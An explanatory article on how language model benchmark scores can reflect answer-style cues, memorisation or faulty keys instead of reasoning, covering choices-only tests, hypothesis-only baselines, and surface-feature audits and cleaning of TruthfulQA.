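# Do language model benchmark scores reflect reasoning or answer-style cues, and how are clusters of confident errors found?

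## What a benchmark score measures and how wording can stand in for reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Developers use benchmarks to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon to be measured, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that turns responses into a number. For example, GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its task is to solve short word problems, and its metric is whether the model's final answer exactly matches the stored one. The resulting score describes performance on the task. Construct validity, a term from psychology, is how well the score also supports claims about the phenomenon. Only 53.4 per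 cent of the reviewed articles offered evidence for it.

### How the number comes about

The multiple-choice format dates from 1914, when Frederick Kelly proposed it as an efficient way to test reading, according to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025). A multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question, and a list of options. One option is the keyed answer. The rest are distractors, which are wrong options that a careful writer makes plausible enough to catch people with a particular misunderstanding. Evaluations now usually show the model the stem and all the options and ask it to choose, whereas earlier ones usually scored each option separately. A program compares the model's choices with the answer key, and the share that match is the accuracy.

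Part of that share comes free. Chance accuracy is what blind guessing would earn on average, 25 per cent with four options and 10 per cent with ten. Chance-corrected accuracy puts tests with different numbers of options on one scale:

chance-corrected accuracy = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On the chance-corrected scale, guessing scores 0 and answering every question correctly scores 1. A raw score of 40 per cent becomes 0.20 on a four-option test and 0.33 on a ten-option test. *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula under its statistical name, Cohen's kappa.

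A free-form benchmark shows the model only the question, without answer options, and the model writes its own answer. Guessing then scores close to zero on most questions, but grading is harder because many different strings can be correct. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference formally, using *A* for the set of all correct answers to a question. A free-form test checks whether the model's response belongs to *A*, while a multiple-choice test shows the model one member of *A* among some distractors and checks whether it can tell them apart, which can be easier than producing a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek v3 picks the right option on a question from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, but answers the same question wrongly when the options are removed.

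### One question, several routes to the mark

Take an invented item:

*A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent and later cuts the new price by 20 per cent. How does the final price compare with the original?*

- (A) It is exactly the same.
- (B) It is always higher.
- (C) It is 4 per cent lower, because the cut applies to the raised price.
- (D) It is 20 per cent lower.

The answer is C, because a coat at 100 goes up to 120 and then down to 96. Someone who cannot do percentages could still choose C because it is the longest option and the only one that gives a reason. These are answer-style cues, which are features of an answer's wording, such as its length, a negation or a hedge, that predict whether the scorer will credit the answer but don't affect whether it is true.

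Examiners have long dealt with such cues. NBME's *Item-Writing Guide* (2021), from the US National Board of Medical Examiners, warns that "testwise" candidates discard options that contain "always" or "never" or do not fit the stem grammatically, and favour an option that repeats a word from the stem. They can also pick the option that shares the most terms with the others. The guide attributes several of these faults to writers' tendency to compose the correct answer first, load it with caveats and teaching remarks, and then take less care over the wrong options.

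"Shortcut" is the broader term for any way of reaching the credited answer without using the ability the question should test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Choosing the longest option is such a rule, and it fails when someone pads the wrong options. Recalling a memorised item also bypasses the ability, but it needs a separate name because it does not depend on any pattern in the wording, and editors cannot remove it by rewriting the options to be uniform. A wrong answer key is a different problem because the error is in the marking.

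| Source of the mark | What happens on the coat question | Is the mark deserved? |
|---|---|---|
| Working the problem | The model computes 100, 120, 96 and picks C | Yes |
| Blind guess | The model picks C one time in four | No, though chance correction allows for it |
| Answer-style cue | The model picks C because it is long and gives a reason | No |
| Memorised item | The training text contained this question with its answer | No |
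| Wrong key | The key lists A, and the model picks A on the theory that equal percentages cancel | No, and a model that computes 96 loses the mark |

Different checks identify different rows. Lengthening the wrong options would mislead a model that chooses by length. Changing both figures to 30 per cent, which makes the right answer 9 per cent lower, would produce a wrong answer from a model that had memorised the original. Neither change would reveal an error in the answer key, so someone has to solve the problem and compare the result with the key.

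Memorisation and faulty marking are common enough to make a well-known test unreliable. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks and uses software tests to decide whether a model's code passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found material faults in the tests or the task description in 59.4 per cent of them. Because the auditors chose tasks on which a model had struggled, that percentage is not an estimate for the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 tasks are in doubt. For certain tasks, every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce the original fix or word-for-word details of the problem statement. A follow-up audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent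 of the tasks in the intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, were also broken. Some of its tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass, so marking errors there can raise scores as well as lower them.

Bad wording can make a score understate a model's ability on some items and overstate it on others. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, used language models to check items from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks against a 19-rule rubric from education research. Averaged across benchmarks, ten models scored 75 per cent on items that broke two or more of the rules and 84 per cent on the others. The rubric covers ambiguity and bad grammar as well as clues to the answer, and on balance the faults seem to lower scores.

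A model can also answer by learned association, which falls between recall and reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this comprehension. For example, a question about someone who wants to go "where the people were" leads to the option "populated areas" with no intermediate steps. The paper reserves "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps in which the problem determines which step comes next and when to stop. A model that has seen hundreds of puzzles about rises and cuts may link the pattern to "lower" without computing anything. Whether that counts as the ability being tested depends on what the benchmark's makers set out to measure, which is one reason a stated definition is useful.

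Many current models write a reasoning trace, the text that comes before the final answer. Using the trace to infer how a model reached its answer assumes that the trace is both valid and faithful, which Nwadike and colleagues treat as separate properties. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and consistent, and faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. "100, 120, 96, so C" is a valid trace, but a model could write it after already choosing option C for its length. They suggest altering a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes with it.

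### From score to ability

People who quote a benchmark score usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The model scores well on the benchmark.
2. Scoring well on the benchmark requires the ability.
3. Therefore the model has the ability.

The argument's form is valid, and its first premise is mostly a matter of record, apart from sampling error. The conclusion depends mainly on the second premise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a capability as a construct, the social science term for something that nobody can measure directly, as one measures height. The second premise therefore needs other evidence, such as a finding that scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate more closely with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz.

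Geirhos and colleagues tell an anecdote about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle shades of colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the rats could no longer do it. They had done well on the test without the ability it was supposed to measure.

If a model could have passed a benchmark by following cues, its score is weak evidence of the ability being tested. The model may still have that ability, just as a student who takes a badly written exam may know the subject well.

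### Three claims about a cue

Discussions of shortcuts often confuse three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the test contains a cue. For example, the answer marked correct might be the longest option in 45 per cent of items, when chance would give 25 per cent. The second is that a model can use the cue to score above chance when it has no other information. The strongest is that a model does use the cue when it sees the whole question, so its answers would change if the cue changed but the meaning stayed the same. Each claim depends on the ones before it but does not imply the next.

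A surface-feature audit trains a simple classifier on wording alone to test whether wording predicts the right answers. A choices-only test hides the question and shows only the options to test whether a model can choose correctly without the question. Success on this test is hard to interpret because a capable model can sometimes reconstruct the missing question from the options and answer that. Testing whether a model relies on wording cues when it sees the full question requires experiments that show it everything and vary the form. Pacchiardi and colleagues studied cues and reliance on them separately. They found that simple word patterns predict the right labels on several benchmarks, but called their evidence on whether language models rely on those patterns inconclusive.

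*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) shows the gap between the second and third claims most clearly. Its experiment used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and decides whether a hypothesis is true, false or undetermined given that premise. Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the hypotheses alone. It still got 70 per cent right, which was possible only because the wording of a hypothesis correlates with its label. A second copy, trained on both the premises and the hypotheses, got 91 per cent right.

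To test whether the second copy, the full model, had also learned to rely on the cues, the experimenters took items that a cue-following model had answered correctly and rewrote the context so that the right label changed, leaving the cue-bearing sentence untouched. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl from a green field to the Sahara. They made 600 such items, half of them from a related task. In seven of the eight kinds of label change, the full model gave the new label 75 to 90 per cent of the time, so it was using the context. In the eighth, from undetermined to true, it did so only 42 per cent of the time. "They don't" in the paper's title is thus a little strong, but for most of these items the full model clearly didn't rely on the cue alone, even though a model can.

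A test that hides part of the input can miss cues in the data. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by planting a code word in each of an example's two sentences, chosen so that the label can be identified only from both words together. A model that sees both sentences can then get every label right without reasoning, but a test that hides one sentence will not detect the cue.

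### Confidence and the assured wrong answer

Accuracy counts all wrong answers equally. A model that gives option A of the coat question a probability of 0.35 and one that gives it 0.97 both lose one mark. Confidence is the probability of being right that an observer infers from a model, usually from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer, its own statement of how sure it is, or the share of repeated attempts that agree. Calibration is how closely these numbers match the actual rate of right answers. A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. To look for groups of confident errors, researchers often convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together.

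Suppose a model replies to the coat question, "The price is exactly the same, since an increase and a decrease of equal percentage cancel out." This is wrong, but a reader who does not do the sum may well accept it because it is fluent, gives a reason and contains no hedge. A model may likewise choose option C for its length and its "because", and a right answer chosen this way scores a mark without any reasoning to support it. Assured wording does not imply high numerical confidence, since a model can state an answer flatly while its token probabilities are spread over several answers.

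Sometimes the same cue produces both correct answers and confident errors. On a small group of the items Srikanth and Rudinger edited, the model was highly confident in the correct label before the edit and stayed confident in that label after the edit made it wrong. They attribute this to strong cues, subtler than single words, that override the context. They did not test that explanation separately, but if it is right, the cues that produced correct answers on the original benchmark also produced confident errors once the facts changed.

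## Tests that hide the question

If a benchmark's options contained no clues to the answer, a model in a choices-only test would score at chance. With the stem of the coat question hidden, option C ("4 per cent lower, because the cut applies to the raised price") still stands out by its wording. A numerate reader can also use the option to reconstruct the hidden question and solve it. The option mentions a rise and a cut, and a rise and a cut of the same proportion *x* lower a price by *x*², which is 4 per cent when *x* is 20 per cent. Both methods give the right answer, and much of the argument about these tests is over which one models use.

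### Two ways to run the test

In the prompted form, the experimenter changes the input and leaves the model alone. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, proceeded like this:

1. Delete the stem of each item and keep the lettered options.
2. Put some solved examples in front of it, also without stems, so that the model replies with a letter.
3. Record the letter, and give an unusable reply a quarter of a mark, which is what a blind guess among four options is worth.
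4. Compare the accuracy with a majority baseline, which always gives the commonest letter in the answer key.

The wording of the prompt can affect scores, because a model may reasonably refuse to answer a question it cannot see. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave models no examples and told them to use "any strategy necessary". When they tried a more standard prompt, the Gemini and GPT-5 models they checked scored slightly lower, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) left out chat models because they might refuse to answer.

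In the fine-tuned form, the experimenter also removes the questions from a set of training items, trains a model on the options alone with the right ones marked, and then tests it on unseen items. Many benchmarks have no training set, so part of the test set has to be used for training. Training teaches the model whatever separates right options from wrong ones across that benchmark, so the fine-tuned test shows what a model could learn to do with the options alone, rather than what it can already do when prompted.

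### Early results

The method comes from natural language inference. To build SNLI, a large dataset for that task, crowd workers read an image caption and wrote one sentence that had to be true given the caption, one that might be true and one that had to be false. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labelled 67 per cent of them correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34 per cent. The workers tended to use "nobody" or "never" in false sentences and to add a purpose or a cause in sentences that might be true. Some habits probably came from the instructions, where the example of a true sentence was about "animals outdoors", and both words became markers of the "true" label.

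Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their model beat the majority baseline on six of them and scored 69 per cent on SNLI. On a dataset about the roles that people and things play in a sentence, it scored 87 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the best published system that could read both sentences.

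Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items into those their classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 93 per cent on the easy SNLI items and 73 per cent on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The reliance may be weaker than that, because a model that made the same choices as the classifier would have scored zero on the hard items.

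Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger extended the test to large language models. They hid the questions from four open models on three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a short description). The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The highest score was 58.5 per cent, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag. HellaSwag is the only one of the three benchmarks in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

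### A classifier trained on options alone

Chandak and colleagues used the fine-tuned form to measure how much the options in current benchmarks reveal about the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the options alone. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained on a random half of the test items and tested on the other half. The last column below shows their results after the chance correction.

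| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from options alone | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldenSwag (a cleaned subset of HellaSwag) | 4 | 93% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA, binary version (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level subjects) | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |

The raw scores for MMLU and MMLU-Pro are similar, but the scores corrected for guessing differ. The corrected score is (0.39 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 19 per cent, for MMLU and (0.41 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 34 per cent, for MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro's options reveal more about the correct answer, even though its makers added options to make guessing harder.

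Chandak and colleagues suspect that the classifier does well on MMLU-Pro because a language model wrote the added wrong options. Many of MMLU's questions come from human examinations, while GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra options that brought the number from four to ten in MMLU-Pro. If a language model's phrasing differs from an examiner's, a classifier can discard the added options by style without knowing the subject. A classifier that recognised all six added options, and then did as well on the remaining four as it does on MMLU, would score 39 per cent on MMLU-Pro. The actual score was 41 per cent. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since MMLU-Pro differs from MMLU in other ways too.

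However, mixed authorship cannot fully explain the classifier's accuracy. The classifier reached 61 per cent on an imitation of MMLU made with YourBench, a tool in which one language model writes the question and every option from a source document. The model could take the right options from the document but had to invent the wrong ones.

These scores are lower bounds on what the options give away, because a stronger classifier might find patterns that this one missed.

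### What models write when the question is missing

A classifier outputs only a letter, with no reasoning to examine. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger studied models that write reasoning traces, to see whether reasoning makes choices-only success more common and to read the traces themselves.

Twelve models from six developers, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were tested on 1,000 random items from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Each model answered with the question visible and with it hidden, once directly and once after reasoning in each condition. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations when the question was visible (the paper's introduction gives 27) and in 15 when it was hidden. Every model scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 56 per cent on ARC. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's accuracy without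 the question only slightly.

On SuperGPQA, three models (GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R) did nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. Their ordinary scores may therefore depend a good deal on the answer options. When the same models reasoned first, they did clearly better with the question than without it.

For the traces, one researcher read 180 choices-only attempts at ARC items, both right and wrong, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, and sorted what the models did into strategies. A second researcher labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed on 93 per cent. They found five strategies, and a trace could show several at once:

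- *Recalling facts.* One trace picked out "need energy to survive" as true of all living things.
- *Eliminating false options.* Another rejected a food chain because spiders do not eat grass.
- *Noticing patterns among the options*, such as three non-renewable resources and one renewable.
- *Inferring the question.* Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, a model guessed that the question was which resource is renewable, and chose trees.
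- *Shallow cues.* One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number.

Shallow cues appeared in some traces, but the other strategies were more common. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were significantly more likely to end in a wrong answer. When the researchers repeated the exercise on MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

In traces where a model inferred a question, the inferred question matched the meaning of the hidden one in 83 per cent of ARC cases when the model had picked the right option, and in 9 per cent when it had picked a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 per cent. In the 2024 experiments, the comparable figure for LLaMA-2 on ARC was 42 per cent, based on only 43 cases in which the inferred question had led to the right answer.

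Genuine inference would produce a gap like this, because a model that recovers the hidden question will usually answer it correctly. But a model could also choose an option for its style and then invent a question to fit it. If the option happened to be right, the invented question would often resemble the real one. The percentages also cover only traces that contain an inferred question, so they don't measure how many successes came about in some other way.

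Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked in three ways whether the traces can be trusted. Models mostly kept the same answer when they added reasoning. More than 90 per cent of the time, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen. And when the researchers planted oddities in 42 items, such as a duplicate of the right answer or the option "banana", the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer. These checks would expose a trace that contradicts its answer or leaves out an obvious clue. They do not rule out that the choice was guided by slight differences in phrasing between right and wrong options, which are much harder to notice. The researchers call the traces "soft evidence", which seems right.

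### Could the models be remembering?

Cao and colleagues have a third explanation, that the models remember the items rather than following cues or inferring the questions. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks in English and Chinese. InternLM-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 75 per cent on HellaSwag without the question and 89 per cent with it. Shuffling the options made almost no difference, so the models were not simply favouring certain letters. When the team kept each right answer but replaced its distractors with wrong options from other questions, accuracy fell considerably, for example from 49 to 35 per cent for Qwen2-72B on MMLU. They infer that models had memorised particular sets of options along with the answers.

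To test whether contamination, the presence of test items in training data, explains choices-only success, Cao and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 7B on items from 15 MMLU subjects. Its choices-only accuracy rose from 31 to 63 per cent on those subjects and from 28 to 37 per cent on 15 others. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of choices-only success.

The training experiment shows that contamination can produce the effect, but it is weaker evidence that contamination did so in the 17 models, whose training data outsiders could not inspect. In the replacement experiment, options borrowed from unrelated questions no longer suggest any one question, so a model would lose accuracy whether it had been inferring questions or remembering them. The nine-point gain on subjects the model was not trained on also suggests that some of what it learned applied to MMLU in general.

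Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger looked for memorisation in 2024 and found no strong sign of it. They showed models each question with four identical copies of the right answer, with blank options, or with no options, so that only a model that had memorised the letter of the correct option could succeed. Accuracy slightly exceeded the majority baseline only once. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding, because a model that had memorised the text of an answer but not its letter would fail the 2024 tests and still keep its score when the options were shuffled.

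### Is choices-only success a flaw?

Chandak and colleagues argue that any above-chance accuracy in a choices-only test casts doubt on the benchmark, because a model that hasn't seen the question can't be showing that it can answer it. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that an item has little value if models can consistently get it right without the question.

Researchers recognised early on that a model that beats chance with the question hidden may be using common sense rather than answer-style cues. Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues (2019) built *CODAH*, a test of common sense, by rewarding students for writing questions that fooled a language model. With the questions hidden, two models still scored 52 and 53 per cent on four options, about what they would get by ruling out two and guessing. Chen and colleagues allowed that cues such as length might be responsible, but noted that many wrong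 options were plainly absurd. In one, a man phones his mother to tell her that he doesn't have his phone. Rejecting that option takes common sense, which the test is meant to measure. Poliak and colleagues had similarly conceded that a model which uses knowledge of the world may be doing something legitimate, while one which uses statistical irregularities in the dataset is not. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger go further and argue that inferring a missing question can demand more skill than answering the original one.

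Part of the disagreement is about what a score should mean. Knowing that spiders do not eat grass counts if ARC measures how much science a model knows, but is irrelevant if ARC measures whether a model can answer the question put to it. The rest of the disagreement is empirical, and depends on how much of the success comes from knowledge and how much from patterns in a particular benchmark.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the second part in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They took benchmarks about images and video and hid the picture, leaving only the question and options. They first scored Qwen2-7B on this text without training it on the benchmark. Then they divided the test set into five parts, trained the model on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated until every item had a score from a model that had not trained on it. The difference between the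 scores with and without training estimates how much the model learned from the benchmark's own regularities.

On VSI-Bench, which uses templates to generate questions about space in videos, the difference was 17.9 points. More than half of its counting questions have the answer "two", and learning this pattern teaches a model nothing about the world. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, the difference was −0.7 points, although GPT-4o could answer 52 per cent of the multiple-choice items without the image. It seems to have answered these mostly from what it already knew.

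The same subtraction is possible for MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B scored 23 per cent from the options with prompting alone, and 41 per cent after fine-tuning. The first figure may include real knowledge, but the extra 18 points are hard to explain that way, because training on other items' options would teach a model little chemistry or law. Some of the gain may come from getting used to the task, but it is well above the 5.4-point rise that Brown and colleagues saw even on MMStar, where questions were selected because they need the image.

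So the defence works best for large models that have only been prompted, and worst for classifiers trained on the benchmark. Traces can help sort individual items. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger describe an ARC question about which object best demonstrates a heat-releasing reaction, with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When they replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose wrongly. The fault in this item was in its options, which a question writer could fix.

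### Limits on both sides

A model that scores well on the choices alone may still use the question when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaways. A learner who is not shown the context has to use the giveaways, but one who sees everything may still learn the task. Their experiment on language inference supports this: when they edited the context, the model that saw the full input usually followed the changed facts. A simple word-counting model that also saw both sentences got only 16 per cent of the edited SNLI items right, so a model that relied on surface patterns did fail on the edited items.

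*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2025) propose a score based on how far the question shifts the probabilities a model gives to the options.

A low score does not guarantee that a dataset is free of cues either. Besides the planted code words, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* gives an example from real data. A classifier that saw only the SNLI hypotheses scored 70.1 per cent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 per cent, so the classifier solved 15 per cent of the items that had looked free of cues. For one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the added word was "camera". The classifier correctly answered that the hypothesis was false. In the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling,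 a pattern that no test on the hypothesis alone could have found.

A weak test can also miss cues in the answer options. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag chosen to reduce that benchmark's known faults. Models that see only the options score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag when prompted without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, however, Chandak and colleagues' classifier scored 87 per cent on HellaSwag and 93 per cent on GoldenSwag.

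## Classifiers that see only wording, and the cleaning of benchmarks

When a language model succeeds in a choices-only test, it is hard to tell whether it used knowledge, inference, memory or style. A classifier given only simple counts, such as the number of words or negations in an answer, cannot use knowledge of the subject, so if it beats chance, the wording must differ between right and wrong answers. The clearest example is TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods.

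### TruthfulQA and its first repair

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin and colleagues wrote them to elicit imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model makes because its training text makes them likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The smallest version answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but unhelpful. Lin and colleagues marked the models' free-form answers by hand. The best model was truthful on 58 per cent of questions, compared with 94 per cent for a human participant, and the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful.

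The test also has a multiple-choice version, which reuses the true and false reference answers that Lin and colleagues wrote for grading. Many of the false answers are paraphrases of each other. This mattered little while a program scored each option separately, but it became a weakness once evaluators began showing models all the options together.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, and Mark Kurzeja described the weakness in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025). One trick is to rule out options that mean the same thing, since only one option can be right. Another is to choose the odd one out. They combined the two tricks in a decision tree, a short fixed sequence of checks, which could in theory score 79.6 per cent with the question hidden, compared with about 22 per cent for random guessing. Turner's working version, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro to apply the tricks, scored 66.6 per cent.

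Lin, Evans and James Chua responded with a two-option version that pairs a correct answer with the best incorrect one. It has 790 pairs, because 27 questions have no suitable incorrect answer listed. The tricks do not work with only two options. Nearly all the models tested scored higher on the new version than on the old one, and the three took this as a sign that models had not been using the tricks. This is weak evidence, because random guessing also scores much higher with two options.

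### Six features of an answer

The new version removed the paraphrases, but the two answers in a pair could still differ in style. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested this by reducing each of the 1,580 answers to six numbers:

- whether it opens with a negation, such as "no" or "nothing"
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges, with words such as "probably" or "often"
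- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- the share of its words that are distinct

Even one of these features is useful to a guesser. About 25 per cent of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of the false ones. Suppose a guesser always picks the answer that opens with a negation, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. If the two answers in a pair are independent, there are four cases:

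| True answer opens with a negation | False answer opens with a negation | Share of pairs | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.25 × 0.94 = 0.235 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.045 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.015 | 0.5 |
| No | No | 0.75 × 0.94 = 0.705 | 0.5 |

The expected score is 0.235 + 0 + 0.0075 + 0.3525 = 0.595, or 59.5 per cent. The shares in the table assume independence, but the total equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.06) / 2, whether or not independence holds.

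Namjoo and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all six features together. This simple classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is true. They expressed the features in standard deviations to put them on a common scale, and used the same five-part rotation as Brown and colleagues, so every prediction came from a classifier that had not trained on that answer.

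They also kept both answers to a question in the same part of the data, because exactly one answer in each pair is true. If one were in the training data and the other in the test data, the classifier could learn something about the second from the label of the first.

The classifier labelled 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly, with an AUC of 0.715. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497 and was rarely far from that average.

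Most of the signal comes from negation. Removing the two negation features lowers the AUC to 0.592, while removing the hedging feature lowers it only to 0.707. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones.

Namjoo and colleagues caution that a negation can be the right answer to a question about a misconception. Smashing a mirror has no effect on your luck, so the negation in "nothing happens" is part of what makes that answer true. Negation in TruthfulQA is therefore only partly an answer-style cue. Still, a model that always chose the negation would beat chance without knowing which beliefs are false, and a test of truthfulness should distinguish that model from one that knows the facts.

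### The same audit on other datasets

Namjoo and colleagues ran the audit on 13 other datasets, with very different results. These are some of them:

| Dataset | Task | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting made-up answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting made-up medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting misconceptions | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Language inference | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Language inference | 0.591 |
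| FEVER | Checking claims against evidence | 0.578 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 0.509 |

In HaluEval QA, made-up answers average 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3. Without length-related features, the AUC of a classifier that sees only wording drops from 0.973 to 0.544. HaluBench has the same problem because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 items from HaluEval QA. In MedHallu, the cues go beyond length, since word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 and adding the other features raises it to 0.821.

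Accuracy would have been misleading for some of these datasets. On OpenBookQA, a science test with four options per question, the classifier labelled 75 per cent of the options correctly, but marking every option as incorrect would achieve the same accuracy. Its AUC was 0.542, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

A low AUC rules out only these six features as a strong source of clues. SNLI's AUC is 0.591, but the word-counting classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained on its hypotheses did far better than chance. That classifier could use particular words, such as "outdoors", that the six features don't measure.

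Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the word-counting approach to newer benchmarks in 2024. They trained logistic regressions on the words and word pairs in each prompt, and also on measures of readability. Chance-corrected accuracy was above 0.2 on 9 of 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on some tasks, including one on corporate lobbying and one on spatial language. Language models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on items the classifier got right than on items it got wrong. This could mean that the models use the same word patterns, or simply that the items the classifier got right are easier.

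### How Audit-Prune works

Namjoo and colleagues also developed Audit-Prune, an algorithm that removes the pairs that contribute most to the difference in style. It gives each pair *i* a score:

*b*ᵢ = Σ |*β*| × |*d*ᵢ| × *s*ᵢ

The sum runs over the six features. For each feature, *β* is its weight in the classifier, and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the pair's true and false answers, in standard deviations. *s*ᵢ is 1 if the difference is in the same direction as in the whole dataset, and 0 otherwise.

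In an invented example, the true answer has more negations than the false one, by 1.5 standard deviations, and negation has a weight of 0.6. True answers also have more negations across the dataset, so this difference adds 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 to the score. The true answer in this pair is also shorter, but true answers are usually longer. Length therefore adds nothing to the score, because guessing by length would give the wrong answer here.

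The algorithm uses the scores as follows:

1. Fit the classifier to the current pairs and measure the AUC.
2. If the AUC is above a chosen limit, remove the pair with the highest score.
3. Refit the classifier, recalculate the scores and repeat until the AUC is within the limit.
4. Go back through the removed pairs and restore any that would keep the AUC within the limit. Stop when a full pass restores none.

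Refitting matters because removing pairs changes which cues remain. When the researchers calculated the scores once and removed pairs in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. With refitting, it fell to 0.51 with 401 pairs still in the set. The algorithm does not guarantee the largest possible set, because it removes one pair at a time without comparing all combinations. At an AUC limit of 0.55, a variant with a different score kept 67 more pairs.

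The released version, TruthfulQA-476, uses a limit of 0.53. It keeps 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 that the last step restored. The audit has an accuracy of 52.2 per cent and an AUC of 0.528 on these pairs. Both figures are probably a little optimistic, because the algorithm selected the pairs to make the AUC low.

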